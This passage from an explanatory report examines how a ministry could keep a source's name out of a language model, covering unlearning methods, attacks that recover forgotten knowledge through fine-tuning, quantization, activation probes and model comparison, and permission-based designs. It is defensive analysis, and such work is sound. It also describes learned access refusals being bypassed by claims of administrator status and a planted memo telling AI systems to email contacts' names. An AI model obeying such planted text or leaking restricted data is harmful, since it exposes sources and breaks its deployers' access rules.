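Approximate methods adjust the trained model. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary fine-tuning so that each step makes the text to be forgotten less probable. The loss, −log P, can grow without limit, so the procedure keeps distorting the weights long after the source's name has become improbable. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that, in one test, gradient ascent left a very small model with 1.9% of its capability.

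Developers therefore usually add a second set of texts that the model should still predict well, the retain set, and minimise

−L(forget) + α × L(retain)

where L is the average loss on each set and α sets how much weight the retained texts get.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, treats the forgotten text as an answer that the model should avoid. For each text it minimises

(2/β) × ln(1 + (P_new / P_old)^β)

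where P_old is the probability before unlearning, P_new is the current one, and β is a constant. Once P_new is far below P_old, the fraction is close to zero and further reductions barely change the total. NPO therefore eases off where gradient ascent would carry on.

A third method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), alters the model's activations at chosen layers. It pushes activations for the text to be forgotten towards a random direction and keeps those for other text close to their original values. The model then has trouble processing the forgotten subject.

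### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers mostly judge these methods on a few standard tests:

| Benchmark | What the model has to forget | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 1%, 5% or 10% of the material on 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers each | Answers about the forgotten authors and about everything else |
| MUSE | BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels | Word-for-word copying, knowledge of the content, traces of membership, and performance on retained text |
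| WMDP | Expert knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |

Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested unlearning with separate sets of questions about forgotten and retained material. Small changes to these questions, even without any attempt to trick the model, could bring back forgotten information or worsen its answers about retained material. Questions that drew on both kinds of material were especially problematic. Most questions to the ministry's model would draw on both, because the source's reports share their cities, dates and subjects with hundreds of others.

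Multiple-choice scores also partly reflect skill at taking tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer to the biology questions in WMDP gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. A low score does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge either, only that it does not pick the right answer in that format.

The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored well on a test of unlearning but may not have removed the knowledge. An AI judge rated how much each model still revealed about TOFU's forgotten authors, and BLADE scored 0.010, compared with 0.615 for the next-best method and more than 1.2 for six others. However, its unlearning performance fell after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten text. This drop alone does not prove that the knowledge had survived, because a model that had never seen the text would also learn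 from it.

### Knowledge that returns after fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger designed a test that distinguishes facts a model has kept after unlearning from facts it learns during fine-tuning. They used sets of facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of events in the 20th century. They made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 unlearn all the facts in a set, then fine-tuned it on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. The 628 facts contain no information about the 157, so if the model gets the 157 right, its weights must still have held those facts after unlearning.

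The researchers tried gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They counted only settings that lowered the model's accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. For facts from general training, fine-tuning after unlearning with any of these methods recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for some of that figure, but far from all of it.

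Facts that a model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning seemed harder to recover. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on such facts may therefore make an unlearning method look more effective than it is. The result is mildly good news for the ministry, whose model also learned its secrets through fine-tuning.

However, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) recovered facts of that kind in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They used gradient ascent to make a small model forget some of TOFU's invented authors. When asked for the famous books of one of them, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the model named "Tensor Law" instead of "Le Petit Sultan". After fine-tuning on questions that mentioned only another of his books, it answered "Le Petit Sultan" again. The attack recovered such titles more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but worked less well the further the unlearning had gone. An officer who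 had left the ministry with copies of some reports about the source could try the same attack on stolen weights.

According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities that the unlearning method RMU had suppressed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task can accidentally have the same effect.

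*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on harmless text revives forgotten content mainly when the text has the same sentence structure as the forgotten text, and that a shared topic matters less. This is a problem for a ministry whose officers all use the same headings and stock phrases, because training on next year's reports could unintentionally bring back the name. The paper proposes varying the rigid sentence structure of the texts used for unlearning, and reports that this consistently suppressed the effect.

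More recent evidence is somewhat more favorable to unlearning when the attacker lacks the forgotten text. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that an attack's strength comes from access to the forgotten examples, and that indirect substitutes recover far less. After enough training passes over a mixture of forgotten and retained text, the knowledge returned with every unlearning method it tested, although some of that must be fresh learning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method, DareU, that slows this recovery more than gradient ascent or NPO does, but less than retraining without the text. The gap suggests that DareU leaves some trace of the text in the weights.

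### Knowledge that returns after compression

Operators often round a model's weights so that it takes up less memory, which is called quantization. With N bits per weight, a common method stores

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and unlearning moves another weight from 0.234 to 0.225. At 8 bits, the rounding step Δ is 0.00625 and the two values round to 0.23125 and 0.225, so the change survives. At 4 bits, Δ is 0.1 and both values round to 0.2, so compression undoes the unlearning for that weight. If a weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between two steps, a change of size δ smaller than Δ disappears with probability 1 − δ/Δ, which is 91% for this change at 4 bits.

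*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearned models on the MUSE benchmark before and after compression. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After compression to 4 bits, they retained 83%. One model's retained knowledge of the Harry Potter novels rose from 13% to about 89%. This happens because developers unlearn in very small steps to avoid damaging the model. Benchmarks typically use a learning rate of 0.00001 or less, about a tenth or a thirtieth of the rates common in general training. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation.

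This attack needs none of the forgotten text and no further training. An administrator could carry it out by mistake while moving the model to a cheaper computer. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this by taking larger steps in the parts of the model most involved, but the results were very sensitive to the settings. *KUDA* (2026) reports a method whose effects survive compression to 8 and 4 bits, so this weakness may be fixable. The ministry would still have to check every compressed version separately.

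### Traces in the activations

A thief with the weights can also look for the secret in the model's internal layers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a decoder on each layer of an unlearned model, using some of the questions and answers it was meant to forget, then checks whether the decoder can answer the rest. Tests on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP indicate that current unlearning methods mainly stop the model's final stage from using the information, while the earlier layers still contain it.

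In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, gradient ascent destroyed a small model's ability to write anything, but a simple classifier reading the model's activations still scored 0.929 at detecting memorization, the same as before unlearning. Another method, which edits the weights thought to hold a fact, cut recall from 0.978 to 0.000084 but left the classifier's score at 1.000. An attacker who wants to know whether the ministry watches a site needs only this kind of trace. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in two-layer networks, where researchers can read the knowledge directly from the weights, and shows how it can persist after unlearning.

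### Distilling into fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether the fault lies in the old weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. Judged by its answers, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model. A model that started from random weights and was trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

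The researchers then replaced the English model with an unlearned one, which is what a developer would have in practice. Distilling it into fresh weights again made the forgotten skill much harder to recover. Because this costs nearly as much as training from scratch, they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before the distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

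With α at zero nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the student starts from random weights. Higher values of α made the student more resistant to relearning but took more computation. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. The results were weaker on WMDP, where the method lowered an existing model's score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% and did no better overall than some other methods. The researchers suspect that they distilled for too short a time.

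This is the most promising approach for a base model that contains something it should not. However, the evidence concerns broad skills such as Korean and multiplication, while a source's name is a single fact. The small networks that Behrens and Zdeborová trained passed on memorized labels through their probabilities, so an unlearned teacher that still holds the name might do the same. A ministry with a clean base model can avoid this risk by fine-tuning it again.

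### Filtering before training

O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens if a model never learns the material. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword search cleared more than 90% of the documents without further checks. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all the rest, while in the other they used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

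O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models protected after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to RMU, but had no effect on the filtered models. The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined thief could train for longer. They think finding good text to train on would be the harder part.

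A thief can teach a filtered model biology from published papers, but no published text contains a source's name. Filtering should therefore protect a name better than it protects biology, as long as the filter catches every mention. That is difficult, as it is when the ministry scrubs its reports. Filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

### Comparing the model before and after

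Exact unlearning leaves nothing of the removed reports in the new model. But someone who also has the old model can compare the two for clues about what the ministry removed.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, turned this into an attack. They fine-tuned models on a dataset, then unlearned a tenth of it exactly by going back to the base model and fine-tuning on the rest. The attacker has the beginning of a removed passage and can see both models' token probabilities. To choose each next token, the attack calculates

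score = ln P_after + w × (ln P_before − ln P_after)

with w between 1.4 and 2, and ignores tokens that the old model considers extremely unlikely. Suppose that after "our contact, Mr", the old model gives a common surname 30% and the source's surname 10%, and that the new model gives them 32% and 0.1%. The old model alone would pick the common surname. With w = 2, the score is equivalent to P_before² / P_after, which is about 0.28 for the common surname and 10 for the source's. (These figures are invented.)

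The table shows how often the attacker recovered the rest of a removed passage exactly:

| Removed data | Model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors | Llama 2, 7 billion | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
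| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On invented patient records, the rate was 14% with the old model alone, zero with the new model alone, and 21% with both. Retraining therefore works very well against an attacker who has only the new model, but it gives an extra clue to one who kept the old model. The attacker does not need the old weights, because token probabilities saved during an earlier attempt are enough.

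Training the new model on additional, unrelated text hardly helped, even with ten times as much of it as removed data. Adding enough noise to the training to weaken the attack left the model barely better than the base model. The ministry could withdraw some harmless reports at the same time, so that an attacker could not tell which removal mattered. This might hide its reasons, but the amount of removed data made little difference to how much Wu and colleagues could extract.

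Comparing the model before and after unlearning also helps detect whether a record was in the training data, and *WARP* (2025) calls the contrast between the two versions a powerful sign that it was. If the owners of the watched site test their planted memo on both models and only the newer one gives it a low probability, they learn that the ministry had the memo and wanted it gone. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an attack using both versions reconstructed deleted chest X-rays with an average squared error of 0.064, compared with 0.208 for a basic attack on the original model.

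### Records that a deletion exposes

Deleting one secret can make another easier to find. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the records most vulnerable to a privacy attack and retrained the model. Some records that had been safe then became vulnerable to the same attack. According to *SoK* (2023), memorization is relative, and removing some unusual records makes a model memorize others more.

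A likely reason is that a record stands out only in comparison with the rest. If two reports come from the same remote post, the model can learn what they have in common. Once the ministry deletes one, the other becomes the only report of its kind, and the model may have to memorize it to predict it well.

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with personal details in language models. Removing some people's details led the model to memorize other people's, and adding details could also raise the memorization of others by as much as 7.5 times. A clean audit of the old model is therefore weak evidence about the retrained one. If the ministry had 200 sources and removed one, it would have to test again for the other 199, and repeat the tests after each further deletion.

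### Removal, suppression and ordinary users

Bogen and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" covers two different goals, removal (training a new model without the data) and suppression. Policymakers often wrongly expect that achieving either goal will also achieve the other.

The failures under fine-tuning and compression show why suppression is no substitute for removal. It is easier to overlook that removal doesn't make suppression unnecessary, since a model may still produce the removed information from other training data. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator that was trained on no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse but could still draw him, because its data included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. Similarly, after the three reports that name the source are removed, the ministry's model could still infer his workplace from clues in other reports.

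They also doubt that anyone can say exactly what to remove. For example, it is unclear whether a request to delete one person's photographs covers those where the person stands in the background. The ministry would likewise have to decide whether a report on the source's employer, or on his brother-in-law, counts as a report about him. Removing too little would leave the secret in the model, while removing too much would also delete knowledge that the staff need. Suppression has the further drawback that a filter that blocks the source's name has to contain the name.

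Bogen and colleagues accept that unlearning has limited benefits and suggest that courts and regulators ask for reasonable efforts instead of perfect results. A defender of unlearning can go further and argue that, like refusal training, it can prevent leaks to ordinary users, who cannot fine-tune the model, compress it or read its activations. The table supports this for exact unlearning, since even someone who knew how the removed passages began recovered at most 1.3% of them from the new model alone.

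That is a good argument for unlearning, but a weak one for approximate methods in the ministry's case. These methods exist mainly because retraining a base model is expensive, and fine-tuning again on 4,997 reports costs much less. An approximate method could serve as a stopgap for the days or weeks until the retrained model is ready. The ministry would then have to destroy the old weights, their backups and any saved token probabilities. If a copy of the old model is already outside the ministry, retraining won't remove the secret from that copy, and the ministry should warn the source.

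## Separate models, adapters and retrieval

Fine-tuning again without the three reports works because the new model has never trained on them. The ministry could apply this throughout its system by never giving anyone a model trained on reports they aren't allowed to read. It could do this with separate models, separate adapters on a shared base model, or retrieval, which keeps the reports out of the weights.

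### Noninterference

In 1982 the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a strict definition of secrecy between groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. For a language model, let P be the data that a user may read, and let S and S′ be any two versions of the data that the user may not read. The system meets the definition if, for every series of questions and every set A of possible answers,

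Pr[answers in A | P, S] = Pr[answers in A | P, S′]

The ministry could then change the source's name in every report, or delete the several hundred reports on the collection programme, and an uncleared user could not tell.

This is the differential privacy inequality with ε and δ both set to zero, applied to the whole restricted archive instead of one record. The model can still learn everything in P, because the privacy budget is zero only for S.

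A model trained only on P meets the definition because S never enters the calculation. This guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, so it holds even against someone who steals the weights or uses the methods of 2046. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) argues that access control is also all-or-nothing, so a probabilistic protection like differential privacy is not good enough.

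The restricted data can still have an indirect effect. If engineers pick the training settings that work best on secret files, the model depends slightly on those files. If a clerk withholds every report about one port because secret files show that the ministry watches it, someone may notice the gap in P. The definition covers only S, so a model can name the source's workplace without breaking the rule if all three clues to it are in reports that a user may read.

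### The classification of weights

An American classified document carries the highest classification of anything in it. The same rule applied to a model would give its weights the highest classification of anything used to train them, along with every compartment involved. (A compartment is a body of data kept separate from others and open only to people cleared for it.) One secret report among 5,000 would make the whole model secret. The model may have kept nothing of that report, but no test can establish that. A second model distilled from the first should inherit its classification and compartments, because the first model's outputs can carry information that a reader can't see in them.

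The rule is easy to follow when everyone has the same clearance. But with n compartments, a person may be cleared for any of 2ⁿ combinations, and each combination would need its own model. Ten compartments would need 1,024 models, and 20 would need more than a million. Each report would be in the training data of half the models, so deleting one report from the ten-compartment system would mean retraining 512 of them.

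An organisation would need models only for the combinations of clearances its staff hold. A ministry with 300 staff has at most 300 of these, and probably a few dozen. But it would have to train and guard a full model for each one, and one new posting could require another.

### One adapter for each compartment

Adapters cut this cost because they are small and ordinary software can attach or remove them. In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained one adapter for each group of documents with the same access rules and left the base model frozen. When a user asks a question, a small program called a router considers only the adapters the user is cleared for and attaches the one whose subject best matches the question.

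The researchers tested this on pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a compartment. They gave the model the first half of a page it had trained on and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test, in which the researchers removed pages from an adapter's data and retrained it:

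| Base model (about 7 billion parameters) | Right adapter forbidden | Right adapter allowed | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 16.1 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemma | 68.0 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama 2 | 15.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral | 28.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 15.4 |

Deletion is exact and takes little computation by the standards of unlearning. Retraining one adapter took as little as an eightieth of the computation needed to fine-tune on everything. Adding new material also leaves old material undisturbed, because each batch can have its own adapter. When the researchers instead fine-tuned one model on a year of news month by month, it quickly got worse at recalling the first month's news.

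The low perplexities also show that a secret has little protection inside its compartment. A model with a perplexity of 1.4 on a page can reproduce it almost word for word. Anyone cleared for the compartment can try all the extraction and membership attacks described earlier, so each compartment has to be small enough that everyone cleared for it is allowed to know everything in it.

The guarantee is that no text from a forbidden adapter's training data shaped the weights that answer the user. This is slightly weaker than noninterference, because Fleshman and colleagues fitted the router to sample documents from every group, including restricted ones, so secret documents could affect which of the permitted adapters a user gets. That signal would be very faint, and the ministry could remove it by fitting a separate router for each set of clearances. The router chose the right adapter only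 69% to 81% of the time, but these mistakes do not leak anything, since a wrong choice among permitted adapters just gives a worse answer.

### Questions that cross compartments

An analyst cleared for two compartments will want answers that draw on both, but adapters combine badly. When Fleshman and colleagues averaged the two best-matching adapters, perplexity rose from 1.9 to 34.8 for Mistral and from 3.1 to 588 for Gemma.

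Jayaraman and colleagues compared three ways of serving a user cleared for more than one topic: running the topics' adapters side by side and averaging their effects, merging the adapters' weights beforehand, and training a new adapter on the combined data. They measured how much better the permitted adapters answered questions than adapters for other topics did. One test used a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, short factual questions divided into ten topics, and a user cleared for two of them. The gap in exact answers was 20 percentage points for adapters run side by side, 18 for merged adapters and 59 for the jointly trained adapter. Joint training kept its advantage with more topics, but it brings back the 2ⁿ problem, with small adapters in place of whole models. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do not scale beyond a handful of compartments or handle a deep hierarchy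 of permissions.

They also prove that, under all three methods, every answer uses only the base model and weights trained on data the user may read. Their audits check whether a real system does this. An auditor asks the same question twice, once with the access of a user cleared for the subject and once with the access of a user who is not, and expects the answers to differ clearly. This would catch a system that attached the wrong adapter. It would probably miss a single report filed in the wrong compartment, because one report hardly changes an average. The assurance therefore depends on somebody keeping an accurate list of which data went into which adapter.

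In *SecureLLM*, Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues (2024) tried to get the benefit of 2ⁿ models from n adapters. They chose the task of translating questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries, when the layout of each database is itself secret. Retrieval would struggle here because a model that does not know how a database is organised cannot easily tell what to look up.

They trained one adapter for each of three databases. To answer a question, the system runs every permitted adapter separately, and gives each possible next token the highest score that any of them gave it. This suits the task, because usually only one database is relevant at a given point in the query, and its adapter is the confident one. The table shows the average number of edits needed to correct a query's conditions, relative to their length, so lower is better:

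| Method | Computer-generated questions | Questions rephrased by ChatGPT | Meaningless column names |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter trained on all databases and on questions that cross them (insecure) | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| One adapter trained on all databases, but only on questions about one at a time (insecure) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Separate adapters, highest score (secure) | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
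| Separate adapters, outputs added (secure) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| Separate adapters, weights added (secure) | 1.88 | 2.06 | 1.76 |

The secure method did about as well as training on all the databases together, and better in one of three tests, but joint training itself did poorly. The jointly trained adapter got at most 3.3% of the cross-database queries entirely right in any test, while an adapter trained on such queries got most of the computer-generated ones right. The base model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, was weak, and newer models would surely do better. Even so, taking the most confident answer at each step is unsuited to drawing conclusions that need information from two compartments at once, such as identifying a workplace when that takes both the shift pattern in one and the canteen in another.

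That weakness also protects secrets. If the clues to the source's workplace are in different compartments, no adapter is trained on all of them, so training cannot connect them.

Alabdulkareem and colleagues guarantee, in the same terms as the other adapter designs, that the weights a user interacts with have been optimised only on data the user may see. They also mention a problem peculiar to secret work. Some compartments deliberately contradict others to protect sensitive information, so an officer cleared for both the cover story and the truth would get the version from the more confident adapter. They suggest giving more weight to the more secret compartment, but did not test this.

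### Two models that restrain each other

Strict separation also makes each model learn from less. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *DOMBA*, give the example of a model that has to write a company's emails but has seen those of only one department. Their system lets every user benefit from the whole archive, and limits how much any restricted text can influence an answer:

1. The trainer assigns each access level to one of two partitions and trains a model on each partition.
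2. For each access level, the trainer takes the model that has not seen its documents and fine-tunes a copy on them. Users at that level get this copy and the other partition's model, so both of their models know the documents they may read.
3. To choose a token, the system combines the two models as the team's later defence against extraction does, by dividing each model's probabilities by their geometric mean and keeping the lower values.

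A name that only one model has learned gets the low value that the other model assigns it. A word from the user's own documents can still appear in the output, because both models assign it a high value.

The guarantee is a limit on exposure, meaning how far the combined system can favour a token compared with either model alone, after the division by the geometric mean. For each token, take the ratio of the two models' adjusted probabilities, with the larger on top. If G is the geometric mean of this ratio over the whole vocabulary, then

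exposure ≤ √G

If the two models typically disagree by a factor of four, the combined system gives a token at most twice the lower of the two models' probabilities for it. The researchers prove that no other way of combining the two models could guarantee a lower limit.

They tested the system on recipes for ten kinds of dish and on reviews of 50 films, with each dish or film as an access level. The base model was OpenAI's first GPT from 2018, chosen partly because it would know little about recent films. Their inference attack tried to tell restricted ingredients and cast members from ordinary ones:

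| Training | Perplexity on permitted recipes | Perplexity on permitted reviews | Attack AUC, recipes | Attack AUC, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model on everything | 15.61 | 41.55 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A separate model for each level | 27.87 | 54.18 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Two balanced models | 16.85 | 42.48 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The separate models predicted permitted text much worse than the balanced pair, which is the best argument for tolerating some influence from restricted data. This gap would probably be smaller today, because a modern base model would give each compartment far more general knowledge than a small model from 2018. The highest exposure in the whole experiment was 4.69, compared with about 13 billion when the researchers took a plain average of the two models.

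An AUC of 0.62 is still above chance, so the system does not meet noninterference, and Segal and colleagues say it is not perfectly secure. As in the later defence, one of the two models must never have trained on the secret. Segal and colleagues therefore suggest drawing a graph that links any two access levels that share a secret, and keeping connected levels in the same partition. If all the levels are connected, no valid division exists. The ministry's collection programme might connect most of the archive because it has reports from many offices.

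Stolen weights remain a danger, as they do with the later defence. Under the classification rule, each of the two models carries the label of every document in its partition.

### Shared weights that learn the permissions

Other designs train one model on all the data and teach it to reveal restricted information only to authorised users. In SudoLM, which Qin Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, the model learns to withhold restricted knowledge unless the prompt contains a secret key. *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, subtly alters each question according to who is asking, and trains the model to give sensitive answers only when it detects an authorised user's pattern. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) makes the permission decision part of the model's reasoning.

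*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models learn such rules. The researchers invented organisations with 20 roles, put the user's role in front of each request, and fine-tuned six models to answer or refuse accordingly. On a dataset adapted from public instructions, the models wrongly answered between 24% and 34% of unauthorised requests and refused between 17% and 23% of legitimate ones. The researchers deliberately made the test hard. They assigned requests to roles by grouping similar texts, so neighbouring roles had much the same subject matter, and they used garbled or invented roles in some test cases. A real organisation's rules might be clearer, but its secrets also overlap with ordinary business.

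A model that passed every test could still leak the secret, because the secret is in its weights and only a learned refusal protects it.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, apply the same idea to sensitive text in the prompt. They found that telling a model about a user's permissions shifts its activations in a few consistent directions. Their method leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the activations along those directions as the model answers:

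h′ = h + α × Rᵀ(f(Rh) − Rh)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, R picks out the directions that matter, f is a small learned adjustment for the user's permission level, and α sets the adjustment's strength.

The test used medical, financial, logistics and personnel documents, with four permission levels for each type. With no controls, two open models revealed restricted details in about 97% of cases. Putting the rules in the prompt reduced this to 9.0% for the Llama model and 42.2% for the Qwen model. The better version of the new method reduced it to 0.0% for Llama and 2.5% for Qwen. When the researchers added instructions such as a claim to be an administrator, the Llama model leaked in 1.0% of cases. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 63% chance of producing at least one leak. Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, and recommend the method as an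 addition to ordinary access control. It makes most sense where permitted and restricted details share a paragraph and no program can reliably separate them. Otherwise, leaving the restricted text out of the prompt is safer.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing a model's weights by permission is impractical because specialised knowledge and general ability are almost impossible to separate cleanly. This is a strong objection to splitting a model that has already learned everything, but a much weaker one to adapters, which leave the general ability in a frozen base model and put each compartment's knowledge in new weights. Using adapters for many compartments is still expensive and inconvenient, but that is a less serious problem than a failed learned refusal, which may get a source killed.

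### Adapters with a key

Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, combine separate adapters with a learned gate. One adapter trains on the raw private data. A second, defended adapter trains on the same data, either after scrubbing or with differential privacy. The user puts a key at the start of the prompt, and a small network uses the key to select which adapter generates the response. Without a valid key, it selects the defended adapter.

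The gate is more robust than most learned components. It reads the model's activations only at the key's position, and in this kind of model those activations don't depend on later tokens, so nothing a user writes after the key can change the choice of adapter. The researchers also tried all 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary in the key's place, and only the real key activated the private adapter.

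The defended adapter is the weaker part, because people without a key still use weights trained on the private archive. In one test, an attacker tried to pick a person's name from 50 candidates in European court cases. For a Gemma model, the success rate was 65.8% with the key and 6.3% without it, compared with 2% for guessing. Scrubbing also leaves the rest of each record in the training data. A membership attack had an AUC of 0.689 with the key, and 0.628 without it when scrubbing was the only defence. Training the defended adapter with differential privacy, at an ε of about 8, lowered the AUC to 0.503.

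The ministry could protect the source's name fairly well this way and still reveal that it had a report on the watched site. It would do better to give people without a key the base model, or an adapter trained on reports that everyone may read. The design would then meet noninterference for them, as long as the gate learned nothing from the archive. The ministry could also leave out the gate, since ordinary software can check a key and attach the right adapter. Either way, a stolen key opens the private adapter until someone revokes the key.

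### Retrieval with permissions

In retrieval with permissions, a search program finds reports that match the question, checks them against the user's clearances, and puts only the permitted ones in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to control access. If the model was not trained on the archive, it cannot reveal a report that the program has withheld, however the user phrases the question.

To meet noninterference, a search program has to apply the permissions first and calculate its rankings from the permitted documents alone. Search programs often rank documents by how rare the query's words are across the whole collection. If the program removes the forbidden documents only after ranking, the order of the remaining ones still depends on what the forbidden ones contain. Stefan Büttcher and Charles Clarke showed in 2005 that a user of a shared file search could exploit this to learn about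 files they had no permission to read.

With retrieval, the ministry can delete a report without retraining the model. It removes the report, its entry in the search index and any stored copies, and the deletion takes effect at the next question. Revoking a person's clearance works just as quickly. Old prompts and answers in the logs still contain the report's text, so the ministry has to delete those as well. The logs also record which reports each user's questions retrieved, so after a leak the ministry could list what a given person had seen. It could not do this for a person who had queried a model trained on the archive.

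Retrieval fails when the permissions are wrong. If one label in 1,000 is too low, five of the ministry's 5,000 reports are open to people who should not see them. In an old filing system, the same mistake might go unnoticed for years because nobody opens the folder, but a good search program will return the report to anyone who asks about its subject. Mehta worried about this kind of leak between departments in the Pentagon's plan, although with retrieval an administrator can correct the label in a minute.

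Documents can also contain planted instructions. The owners of the watched site, who might plant a memo to test the model's training data, could instead use it to tell any AI system reading it to add the names of local contacts to its next email. A user who only reads answers on a screen gains nothing by this, because the prompt contains only what that user may see. But a model that can send messages or write files might copy secrets to a place where uncleared people can read them. Computer security has had a rule against this since the 1970s, when David Bell and Leonard LaPadula proposed that a program that has read secret data may not write to anything less secret. The ministry could enforce this rule with ordinary software that limits each session's outputs to people cleared for everything in its prompt.

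Fine-tuning exposes the archive to the people who train the model each time they train it. Retrieval adds pieces of the archive to the prompt with every question, and whoever runs the model can read the prompts. If an outside company runs it, the company's logs gradually fill with the ministry's most useful reports. For permanent secrets, the model therefore has to run on the ministry's own isolated machines, and even there the logs need the same protection as the archive.

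### What the ministry gives up with retrieval

For looking up facts, retrieval may work at least as well as fine-tuning. In 2023, Oded Ovadia and colleagues compared retrieval with further training on plain text, and retrieval consistently did better, both on facts from the models' earlier training and on new ones. The models had trouble learning new facts from the training text, though training on many different wordings of the same fact helped. To teach a model the source's name reliably through fine-tuning, the ministry would have to repeat the name in many forms, and repetition also tends to make a secret easier to extract.

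Segal and colleagues note that retrieval without training may not be enough to change a model's style and tone or to teach it a field's terminology. In 2024 Angels Balaguer and colleagues tested fine-tuning and retrieval on questions about agriculture. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than six percentage points, and retrieval added a further five. A ministry that used only retrieval might therefore lose a few points of accuracy, though results from agriculture will not carry over exactly to diplomacy.

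Prompt size also limits retrieval. Each adapter in the AdapterSwap experiments was trained on more than 50 million tokens on average, far more than a model can read at once. Fleshman and colleagues add that models rely most on the beginning and end of a long prompt, that irrelevant documents make their answers worse, and that long prompts make answers slower. If the ministry's reports average 3,000 tokens, the whole archive is 15 million tokens long, so every answer depends on the search program finding the right few reports. A model trained on the whole archive would have the greatest advantage on questions about patterns across many reports, such as how officers' views of a port have changed over ten years.

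The ministry could combine the two methods by fine-tuning on reports that every user may read and using retrieval for everything restricted. Fine-tuning would teach the model the headings, the phrasing and much of the regional vocabulary. The model would know less about subjects that appear only in secret files, but most of what makes a draft sound like the ministry's own is probably in its routine reports too.

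### The designs compared

| Design | Guarantee for uncleared users | To remove a report | Main cost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model for each set of clearances | Restricted data have no influence | Retrain every model that used it | Up to 2ⁿ models | Misfiled reports |
| One adapter per compartment | The same, if the router is also free of restricted data | Retrain one adapter | Poor answers across compartments | Misfiled reports, traces in the router |
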